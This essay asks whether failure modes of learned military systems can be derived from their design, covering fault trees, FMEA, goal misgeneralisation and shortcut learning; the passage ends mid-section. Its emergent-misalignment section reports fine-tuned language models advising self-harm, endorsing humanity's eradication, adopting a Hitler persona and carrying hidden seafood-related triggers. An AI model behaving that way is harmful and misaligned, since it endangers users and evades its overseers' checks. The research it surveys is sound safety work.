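# Why the failure modes of learned military systems cannot be derived from their design

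## What does it mean to derive a failure from a design?

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to find out how a machine could kill, injure or destroy before it enters service. Engineers do much of this work on paper, reasoning from the design documents to the accidents that could follow. Design documents are whatever the builders write before or while they build, including requirements, architecture, interfaces and code. Armed forces have long worked this way. ASEMS's *FMEA/FMECA*, a page of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, traces failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to a US military procedure of November 1949. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *JFTA-Bench*, date the other classic method, fault tree analysis, to Bell Laboratories in 1962.

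Some military equipment now contains learned components, whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The claim examined here is that nobody can derive the failure modes of such equipment from its design. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "failure mode" and "derive" mean, and safety engineers use both terms in fairly settled ways.

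### Hazards, failures and faults

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that results in death, injury or damage. An air-defence battery that could launch at a friendly aircraft presents a hazard even if it never does. Unlike a hazard, which involves the whole system and its surroundings, a failure belongs to a part. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides *Failures and Failure Classification*, which draw on the international safety standard IEC 61508, define a failure as the event in which an item loses its ability to perform a required function. The state the item is in afterwards is called a fault. A shutdown valve that has to close within 15 seconds has failed if it takes 16.

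A part can also do harm while working perfectly. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses "fault" more broadly than the slides do. It includes command faults, in which a component operates properly but at the wrong time or place, typically because something upstream sent it a bad signal. An example is a launcher that works properly but fires on a friendly aircraft because a computer labelled the aircraft hostile.

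IEC 61508 divides failures into two kinds by cause. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, such as a worn bearing or a corroded contact, and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake in the design, manufacture or procedures, and it recurs whenever its triggering condition does, until someone corrects the mistake. For example, a program that miscounts the days in a leap year does so on every machine that runs it, so a spare machine with the same program gives no protection.

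In the standards, a "failure mode" is the way in which a failure shows itself. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute; its failure modes are no output, too little, too much, and too much fluctuation. In the same sense, the failure modes of a program that sorts aircraft into hostile and friendly are calling a friend hostile, calling an enemy friendly, answering late, and giving no answer. Anyone who knows the program's job can produce that list, whether or not the program is a learned one, so under this definition the claim that failure modes cannot be derived from the design would be false. A safety board wants to know which friendly aircraft the program will call hostile, and in what circumstances. The claim is therefore only worth arguing about if a failure mode includes the conditions that bring about the failure.

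### Building a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards. The analyst writes the event at the top, identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and stops at failures of single components. Two kinds of gate connect the events. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones do; under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. A few trees can cover a very large system. Vesely and colleagues report that the analysis of the Minuteman nuclear missile needed three, one each for inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and fault launch.

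Here is a much smaller fault tree, for an invented air-defence system with invented numbers. Three barriers stand between a friendly aircraft and a missile. A radio identification check sends the aircraft a coded signal, which its transponder should answer. A track classifier labels each radar track hostile or not hostile. In this version, engineers wrote the classifier's rule by hand, and it labels a track hostile if the aircraft is outside the agreed flight corridors, below 3,000 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. Finally, an operator can stop the launch. According to the architecture documents, the system fires only if the identification check gets no valid reply, the classifier labels the track hostile and the operator does not intervene, so the tree joins these three conditions with an AND gate. If either automatic check could authorise a launch without the other, the tree would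 join those two checks with an OR gate instead, and the system would be far more dangerous.

Suppose that, for each friendly aircraft that comes into range, the identification check fails 1 time in 1,000, the classifier is wrong 1 time in 1,000, and the operator fails to intervene 1 time in 10. An AND gate over independent events multiplies:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

The system engages one friendly aircraft in 10 million. An analyst can divide each branch into more specific causes. The identification check might fail because the transponder is dead (5 in 10,000), because the crew loaded the wrong code (3 in 10,000) or because the ground equipment has broken down (2 in 10,000). An OR gate combines these causes. Because their probabilities are small, they very nearly add, and the sum is the 1 in 1,000 already used.

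The answer is a rate per aircraft. At that rate, a battery that meets 10,000 friendly aircraft in its service life has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting one down. The Department of Defense generally rates a mishap "Improbable" if its probability is below one in a million, and an analyst who compares the result with a threshold like that has to make sure both figures measure the same thing.

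### Building an FMEA

FMEA runs in the opposite direction, from the part to the system. For every component, the analyst asks how it can fail, what might cause that, what the effects would be and how serious, how anyone would notice, and what safeguards exist. The answers fill one row of a table. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes versions of FMEA that also score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number" for ranking the rows.

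The analysis cannot begin without the design. ASEMS lists as a disadvantage that the method needs a hierarchical drawing of the system, which the analyst usually has to make first. In the NASA Goddard Space Flight Center handbook *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), the design team supplies block diagrams, the function of each element, the mechanical, circuit and code design, and how the elements depend on each other for data, power and heat. For the invented classifier, the row might look like this.

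| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track classifier (hand-written rule) | Labels a friendly aircraft hostile | Aircraft leaves its corridor low and fast, for instance to get round a storm | One of three barriers to engagement is gone | Operator compares the label with the flight plan | Identification check; operator's veto |

The entry under "Cause" was derived directly from the rule. An engineer who has the rule can say exactly which friendly aircraft it will mislabel, and can then count from flight records how often friendly aircraft fly in a way that triggers the error. The classifier's figure of 1 in 1,000 would come from this count.

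Strictly speaking, that failure is systematic, because the same aircraft on the same path would get the same wrong label every time. It can still be given a probability, as Lundteigen and Rausand allow, because the storms that trigger it occur at random. Khlaaf (2023), however, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA and fault trees were developed for hardware parts with known functions and measured failure rates, that software fails systematically, and that the techniques therefore suit neither software nor AI. By contrast, Lindsey's handbook routinely applies FMEA to software, down to single decisions in the code. Both positions seem to have some merit. In the invented row, the method could handle a systematic failure, but only because somebody could name the triggering condition and count how often it occurs.

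### What the method takes from the design

The arithmetic depends on three inputs: a list of the ways each part can fail, a probability for each way, and a judgement about whether the parts fail independently. An error in any of them can make the result badly wrong.

Vesely and colleagues show how much a failure estimate depends on the list of failure modes, using two amplifiers wired in parallel so that either can do the job alone. Each fails 1 time in 1,000, so if they fail independently, both are out 1 time in a million. But amplifiers fail in different ways. About 90% of failures are "open", which leaves the other amplifier working. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier brings down the whole system. The remaining 5% cover 28 miscellaneous modes, which their handbook cautiously assumes do the same. Adding up the short circuits and miscellaneous failures of both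 amplifiers gives the same system a failure probability of 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the first estimate.

The 90% and the two 5% figures come from what the handbook calls "prior experience with this type of amplifier", not from the drawings. Engineers identify the part from the design document and take the probabilities from records of many similar parts, so deriving a failure from a design has always required experience as well as the design.

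Independence is the input that is easiest to get wrong, because multiplying takes it for granted. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and the handbook tells analysts to define the second event under an AND gate in exactly that way, as "input B given the occurrence of A", wherever one failure affects the other. In the air-defence example, think of a fighter coming home with battle damage. Its transponder is dead, and its pilot is taking the shortest way back, low, fast and outside the corridor. Suppose that among friendly aircraft that fail the identification check, 1 in 10 also breaks the corridor rule. The sum is now 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times worse than before, although each barrier taken singly is as reliable as it was. An engineer can see this coming, since the rule and the transponder's wiring are both there to read, but she has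 to think of the damaged fighter first.

Sometimes nobody thinks of a possible failure. Vesely and colleagues say that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst finds most credible, and that an exhaustive analysis is impractical. When a calculation gives a failure probability of around 10⁻¹⁶, they take it as a sign that the system will fail far more often than that, in some way the analysis left out. The standard for judging learned components is therefore imperfect, since nobody has ever derived all the failures of a complicated machine from its design.

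### What a learned component is

A learned system replaces the hand-written rule with a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A model can have anywhere from a handful of weights to many billions. This one takes in measurements of the radar track (speed, height, heading and echo strength) and returns a probability that the aircraft is hostile, though that probability is useless while the weights are random.

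Training improves them. The engineers collect past tracks for which they know the right answer, and choose a loss, a formula that scores how bad each of the model's answers is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the truth. If the model gives a friendly airliner a 90% chance of being hostile, it has put only 10% on the truth, and the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. If it gives a 20% chance, the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22. The training program works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the average loss over the examples falls a little, makes the nudge, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. In symbols, with w for the weights, L for the average loss and η for the size of the step:

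new w = w − η × (slope of L at w)

At no point does anyone write down a rule about corridors. The model may end up using something like one, or it may not.

Before training, the engineers set some of the tracks aside. After training, they run the model on these tracks, and the share it gets right is the held-out accuracy. This lets them detect a model that has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out tracks come from the same collection as the training tracks, so they share its range and mix of situations, known as the training distribution. A held-out accuracy of 99.9% means one error in 1,000 on tracks of that kind, and does not measure accuracy on other kinds.

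Military uses vary more in their inputs than in this procedure. In image-based target recognition, the model receives a picture from a camera, an infrared sensor or a radar and returns a type of vehicle. In signal classification, it receives a stretch of radio emission and returns the kind of radar or radio that produced it. In flight control, it receives the aircraft's speed, attitude and position and returns movements of the control surfaces. Training for flight control often differs somewhat, because there is no stock of correct answers to copy and the model learns instead from a score for how well a simulated flight went. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, notes that this kind of learning can discover very effective controllers for complex systems, but that relying on them can lead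 to unstable behaviour and crashes.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that "the failure modes of learned military systems cannot be derived from their design" looks hard to defend if it means that the hazards cannot be identified from the design documents. The top event of the fault tree, the air-defence system engaging a friendly aircraft, came from what the system is for and what it can do. It launches missiles in airspace that friendly aircraft also use, and it would still do so if a trained model replaced a written rule.

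It could also mean that the probabilities of failure cannot be derived from the design. Taken literally, that would apply to the amplifiers too, since their failure rates did not come from their circuit diagrams either. A stronger version, and the one worth testing, is that neither the design documents nor records of similar parts give a trustworthy figure for the conditions in which the system will fight. Even if that is so, hazard analysis can go on without numbers, though NASA's experience is not a strong argument for doing so. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency turned away from quantitative risk analysis after one calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident of 1986.

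On the remaining reading, an engineer can learn from the documents that the classifier will sometimes call a friend hostile, and perhaps even how often, but not what conditions will trigger the error, such as external fuel tanks or a sharp turn in heavy rain. With the hand-written rule, she could find the triggering conditions in the rule itself and enter them in the "Cause" column. For the learned classifier, she has the requirements, the architecture, the training code and the plan for collecting data, but the weights that will classify aircraft do not exist until the training has run.

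## What fixes a trained model's behaviour, if not its specification?

Suppose the engineer still tries to fill in the "Cause" column for the learned track classifier, using only what her team wrote before training. Each document rules out some behaviour, and the architecture rules out more than one might expect.

### Five documents and what they settle

A specification might require the model to label 999 tracks in 1,000 correctly, each within two seconds. This defines what counts as a failure but has no effect on which labels the model assigns.

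The architecture specifies the classifier's inputs, which are speed, height, heading and echo strength. Two aircraft with identical readings will get the same label whatever the weights are, so if one is friendly and the other hostile, the classifier must be wrong about one of them. An engineer can therefore derive this failure mode and the condition that triggers it from the design. She can also count the multiplications needed for each track and work out how late an answer could be. But she cannot tell from the architecture where the classifier will draw the line between friendly and hostile among tracks whose readings differ.

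An engineer can work out from the loss which way the errors will lean. The logarithmic loss penalises mistakes on hostile and friendly tracks equally, so a model that fits its data as well as possible will call a track hostile if more than half of the training tracks like it were hostile. If the team multiplies the penalty on friendly tracks by ten, that threshold rises from one half to 10/11, or about 91%. But the training program calculates the loss only on the training examples, so a track unlike any of them adds nothing to it, whatever label the model would give that track.

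The data plan might call for 50,000 labelled tracks from three radar sites over a year. The collected data then determines the right answer for each track, but it also contains patterns that nobody planned. For instance, most of the friendly tankers recorded that year might have been flying the same exercise at the same height, and a model may come to rely on such a pattern as a shortcut.

The training procedure covers the starting weights, the order of the examples, the size of the steps and when to stop. Many settings of the weights usually fit the examples about equally well, and the procedure determines which of them training produces. Some of the procedure is arbitrary. For example, a program typically generates the starting weights from a single number, the random seed, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

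### Specification by data

Requirements for ordinary software also leave things open, but programmers then write the missing detail as code. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, that this difference matters for safety work because traditional methods check a program against a specification that somebody has defined deductively. Such a specification either states which output goes with which input or gives the rules of calculation. Engineers verify the program by comparing it with the specification, and validate the specification by asking whether it captures what people wanted.

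Developers specify a learned component inductively. They choose a data set and a training objective, and training extracts a pattern that is supposed to hold for unobserved cases. Verification then lacks a standard to check the model against. As Kroll and Berzins ask, "Without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?"

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same distinction between AI whose rules people wrote and models that learn a procedure from examples. It treats the former as "just software", which needs no new test methods, and reserves its new advice for the latter. Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many learned models, according to the guidebook, partly because their output depends in complex ways on the training data.

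Having no written rule can be an advantage. Kroll and Berzins contrast data-driven systems with model-driven ones, such as a program that diagnoses engine faults using fault trees and maintenance manuals. A model-driven system is easier to verify, because its builders have declared all its parts. It can be harder to validate, because the rules may hide the assumptions behind them. The corridor rule, for example, depends on somebody's decision that a hostile aircraft flies below 3,000 metres, but it doesn't show where that figure came from. With the learned classifier, the engineer can at least look up which tracks it was trained on and ask who labelled them.

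Gaps in the data matter more when a system works in an open world, where the possible answers are not limited in advance, than in a closed one, such as a gate that has to recognise the staff of one building. In an open world, a classifier with a fixed number of categories will eventually meet an object that belongs to none of them, and it must give a wrong answer unless it has some provision for "none of the above". Kroll and Berzins give the example of an adversary who fields a new vehicle, which an image-recognition system would fail to recognise even as something new. Air defence is an open world, and the enemy has good reason to keep introducing objects that the system has not seen.

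The National Academies conclude that the data specify what a learned component should do, and that this specification "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This is often plausible for flight control. If the correct elevator angle is 4 degrees at one airspeed and 2 degrees at a slightly higher one, 3 degrees is a reasonable guess for the speed halfway between. The assumption doesn't apply to a classifier's labels, because there is no label halfway between friendly and hostile. It also doesn't cover an aircraft faster than any in the training data, because its speed doesn't lie between those of two examples.

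Written specifications are also incomplete, because nobody thinks of every case. But the corridor rule still gives an answer for every track, even one its author never imagined, while a data set gives answers only for the tracks it contains. The National Academies recommend that designers specify how much data a component needs and in which ways the data must vary, and the engineer could include both in her plan. They also find that nobody can check before deployment whether the data cover all the kinds of variation that matter.

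### If the weights are determined, why can't they be derived?

A serious objection to this argument is that training is a calculation. Given the same examples, code, hardware and seed, each step computes the same slope and makes the same change to the weights, so the final weights are the same every time. (Parallel processors must also add up rounded numbers in the same order, which ordinary training runs often don't ensure.) The classifier's behaviour therefore follows from its design as strictly as the corridor rule's does.

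The objection is correct, and it shows that learned behaviour is determined. But it is less help in filling in the "Cause" column, because a design can entail a fact that an analyst can extract only by carrying out the calculation. Training a model with 10 million weights for 100,000 steps involves a trillion changes to weights, each dependent on the steps before it, and an analyst who worked through them all would have trained the model.

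She would then have the weights, but would still need to find the inputs on which the model goes wrong. That might be manageable if the model had only four input variables. If each can take 1,000 values, there are a trillion combinations, and a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in under 12 days. Someone would still have to judge which of the labels were wrong. But for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

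The claim worth defending is that an analyst cannot work out the failure modes without running the training and testing the result. Ordinary software is partly similar, since large programs also surprise the people who write them. With the corridor rule, however, an analyst can read the rule instead of trying every track. Whether learned components allow a similar shortcut is an empirical question.

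The plan for collecting training data is clearly part of the design. The data themselves are less clearly so, because they are partly a product of the world, although Kroll and Berzins point out that people choose the methods of measurement. If the data count as design, the engineer can search them for gaps, such as a missing season or type of aircraft, which is well worth doing. But she would still have to carry out the trillion steps, and experiments on two very different kinds of model show how much a training plan can fail to reveal about the outcome.

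### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it by trial and error. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated varied levels so that a network could not memorise them, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

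For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place. The trained agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The result was consistent across training runs with different seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as though it had a different goal from the one the designers rewarded.

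The success rate alone could easily have hidden the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Someone who read the training plan could have foreseen part of this. The researchers had deliberately put every coin at the right-hand end to see whether the agent would learn the wrong goal. The remedy was also a change to the plan. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels improved the results greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough.

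The researchers could not tell from the plan which wrong goal the agent would learn, because "go to the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all earn full reward when the coin is always by the right-hand wall. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. But the actor had learned something else, since when the researchers made the wall passable, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. To find this out, they needed a trained agent and a test built for the purpose.

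One experiment is also an unreliable guide to the next. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used mazes and coloured objects, but found that shape generally counted for more than colour. The difference in objects may fully explain the difference in results, but predicting both results would have taken some luck.

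Even so, Brown and Young offer good evidence that there can be a shorter route from a training plan to the behaviour it produces. They trained 298 agents, some on one goal and others on two in succession, and recorded which object each preferred in 276 mazes with different pairs of objects. They then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training plan, using 57 adjustable numbers shared by all the agents. They fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. The model is far simpler than the agents' networks, which had 4.8 million weights each.

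This counts against the claim that nobody can predict behaviour in new conditions from a training plan. But the prediction depends on experience, as the amplifier failure rates did, because somebody first had to build and test many similar parts. A defence contractor might be able to afford that for a small classifier and a good simulator. It would still have no records for any wartime condition that the simulator left out.

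### Emergent misalignment

In the other experiment, nobody set a trap. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small, specialised data set. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the data set consisted of 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers even to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or advocating the eradication of humanity. One would have expected the training only to make its code worse. Such a broad change after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

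The controls are further evidence that a model's behaviour is hard to predict from the contents of its training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on insecure code that the prompts had requested for harmless educational purposes. An inspector who checked only the code would have found the same flaws in the educational data set as in the one that produced the effect.

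Later experiments produced the effect with other training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data each gave 1,344 answers to unrelated questions, of which 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%, respectively, were misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that misalignment in the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0 to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

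Apparently no one predicted emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to do so. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about what is probably the same survey. He called it "a little survey", so it should not be given too much weight, but he also knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalisation. In a talk on the follow-up work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed that general misalignment is a more efficient and stable way for a model to fit the data than narrow misalignment. They added that they had not validated their measures for prediction.

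Reading every training example might not help either. Evans described another experiment to Qureshi, the podcast's host, in which his team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify itself as Hitler and to give his opinions on politics, a subject the team had carefully kept out of the data. It made the connection using what it had already learned in its original training. Counting the data as part of the design therefore also solves less than it might seem to, because the relevant data for a fine-tuned model include everything used to train the base model, which the engineers who fine-tune it may never have seen.

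The failures can also have specific triggers. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Further training on good examples does not reliably remove such triggers. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. It still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when its standing instructions resembled its earlier coding work.

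Two papers give reason for caution about the whole phenomenon. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it brittle and sensitive to minor properties of the data, such as response length. *Position* (2026), a critical review of this kind of research, measured misalignment rates of 5.88% and 4.52% after fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences, compared with the 4.01% that earlier work had reported for malicious code. If that comparison holds up, misalignment does not require malicious content. Neither finding makes the outcome easier to predict from a training plan, since a planner is unlikely to think of response length as a safety property. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 data sets and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in very different ways, so even a correct forecast of the rate would not identify the failure mode.

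Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the training prompts and 822 test prompts through the base model and measured how far its internal activity on each test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering and 0 no relation. Changing only the format of the content, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

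That is a real prediction, made without running the fine-tuning, but it is limited. Li and colleagues selected test prompts that could plausibly draw a malicious answer, averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only after fine-tuning and testing the models. The method ranks prompts by risk, but an analyst would still need some other way to learn that fine-tuning on insecure code leads to malice. She would also need to measure the trained base model, which no design document contains.

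## Why do models learn shortcuts, and can designers foresee them?

A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer in training and in ordinary tests but is not the feature the designers intended. A track classifier has learned a shortcut if it recognises friendly tankers by the height at which they flew in one exercise. Each shortcut has its own triggering condition, which in this example is a tanker flying at a different height. If designers could list a model's shortcuts before training it, they could fill in much of the "Cause" column.

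### Why the held-out test misses shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model could learn into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, and most of those are useless. Within it are the rules that fit the training examples, and within those are the rules that also pass a held-out test. The smallest set contains the rules that also work off-distribution, including the intended rule. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the held-out test but fail off-distribution.

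"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, so it did well on held-out pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

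A bigger held-out test would not have helped. Two rules can differ in accuracy only on examples they answer differently, so if they disagree on a fraction *d* of the training distribution, their accuracies there differ by at most *d*. For shape and position in the toy example, *d* is zero. Suppose the height rule and the intended rule for tankers disagree on 1 track in 10,000. Their accuracies then differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, which would probably not show up in a test on a few thousand tracks. In wartime, when tankers fly at whatever height is safest, the two rules might disagree on nearly every tanker.

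Designers can rule out some shortcuts before training. The stars-and-moons network was fully connected, so its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the position shortcut. It could still have learned to count white pixels.

### What makes one cue win

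Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the combination of the training data, the architecture, the loss and the method of adjusting the weights. The usual logarithmic loss does little to make a model learn a second cue once it has learned one that works. When a model puts 99% on the right answer for every example, its average loss is about 0.01, and there is hardly any slope left to move the weights towards another cue.

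Whether a model uses a cue depends on how easily it can extract the cue from the input, as well as on how often the cue indicates the right label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties availability and predictivity. The researchers built artificial data with two cues, one right 90% of the time and the other right less often but amplified so that it took up more of the input. When the less predictive cue was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias. In a version with pictures, a standard image network favoured the colour of the larger of two shapes even when the smaller shape's colour was the better guide. That may be why models so often rely on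 the background, which fills most of a photograph, instead of the object in front.

Training also favours simple cues. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a colour photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. A network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. But four standard networks trained on the whole pictures reached 100% by using only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs made essentially no difference to their outputs, while randomly replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

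Networks can rely on a simple cue even when a more accurate one is available. In a second experiment, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and several more complicated cues were always right. A cue counted as simpler if a boundary needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complicated ones and scored 100%. Networks trained with it scored about 95% on held-out data, and fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled it. Training several networks and averaging their answers, a common way to make predictions more robust, still left the complicated cues unused.

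This gives designers a rule of thumb that a model will probably settle on the easiest cue that does the job, but the rule is of limited use because a cue that is easy for a network may be nearly invisible to a person. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes and changed a single pixel in each training picture, using the same position and colour throughout a class. A network trained on the altered pictures classified only 15.6% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 94.0% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Six different architectures all scored between 11% and 23%. Wu and colleagues planted the cue deliberately, so their experiment does not show how often such cues occur in ordinary data.

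### Two cases from medicine

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

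Part of the 0.931 score seems to have come from recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone would score 0.861. That rule can't distinguish between X-rays from the same hospital, and the network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two hospitals. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

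Someone with the data plan could have suspected that a network would use the hospital as a cue, because the difference in pneumonia rates was visible. It was harder to anticipate that a network could also distinguish, without error, portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one kind of image with its shades inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

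The other case is a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. It estimated the probability that a skin lesion was melanoma, after training on more than 120,000 images. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) compares its results on pictures of 107 harmless lesions and 23 melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the harmless lesions without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. The equivalent error in an air-defence system is calling a friend hostile. Doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them, and the study suggests that ink was common in the melanoma pictures used for training. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the ink, the network cleared 97.2% of the harmless lesions. This was better than on unmarked skin,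 so perhaps something else around the lesions also misled it.

### The network that learned the weather

According to the best-known story about shortcuts, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training, then failed on a new set. Somebody eventually noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

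There is no good evidence that the tank story happened. Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the nationality of the tanks, the number of photographs, and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to trace the story, considered a well-known collection of military images as the source but rejected it because the story was already in print by 1992. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in an article that year, but Hubert left that word out when he retold it in a book.

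The rumour most likely began with a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled going to a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He apparently never said that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen connects the talk with work by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, who published a tank-recognition system for aerial photographs in 1964. Their group processed the images in a way that removed overall brightness, so the system probably could not have made this mistake. The Army then classified the final reports, which may have helped the rumour survive.

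Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely vary the brightness and colours of training pictures, start from networks already trained on a million varied images, and check which parts of a picture affect the answer. People also move networks to new settings all the time with reasonable success. This correction is fair, because in Indiana the pneumonia network still did much better than guessing, and few documented shortcuts make a system useless. But the skin-lesion network is a real example of what the story warns about, and it was in an approved product. A system that works fairly well in most conditions may also get less scrutiny than one that obviously fails. And the checks Branwen lists work best for cues that somebody has thought of, such as brightness.

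### Removing a shortcut that somebody has named

Once designers suspect a cue, they can try to make it worthless. If pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, then

P(pneumonia, given the hospital) = P(pneumonia)

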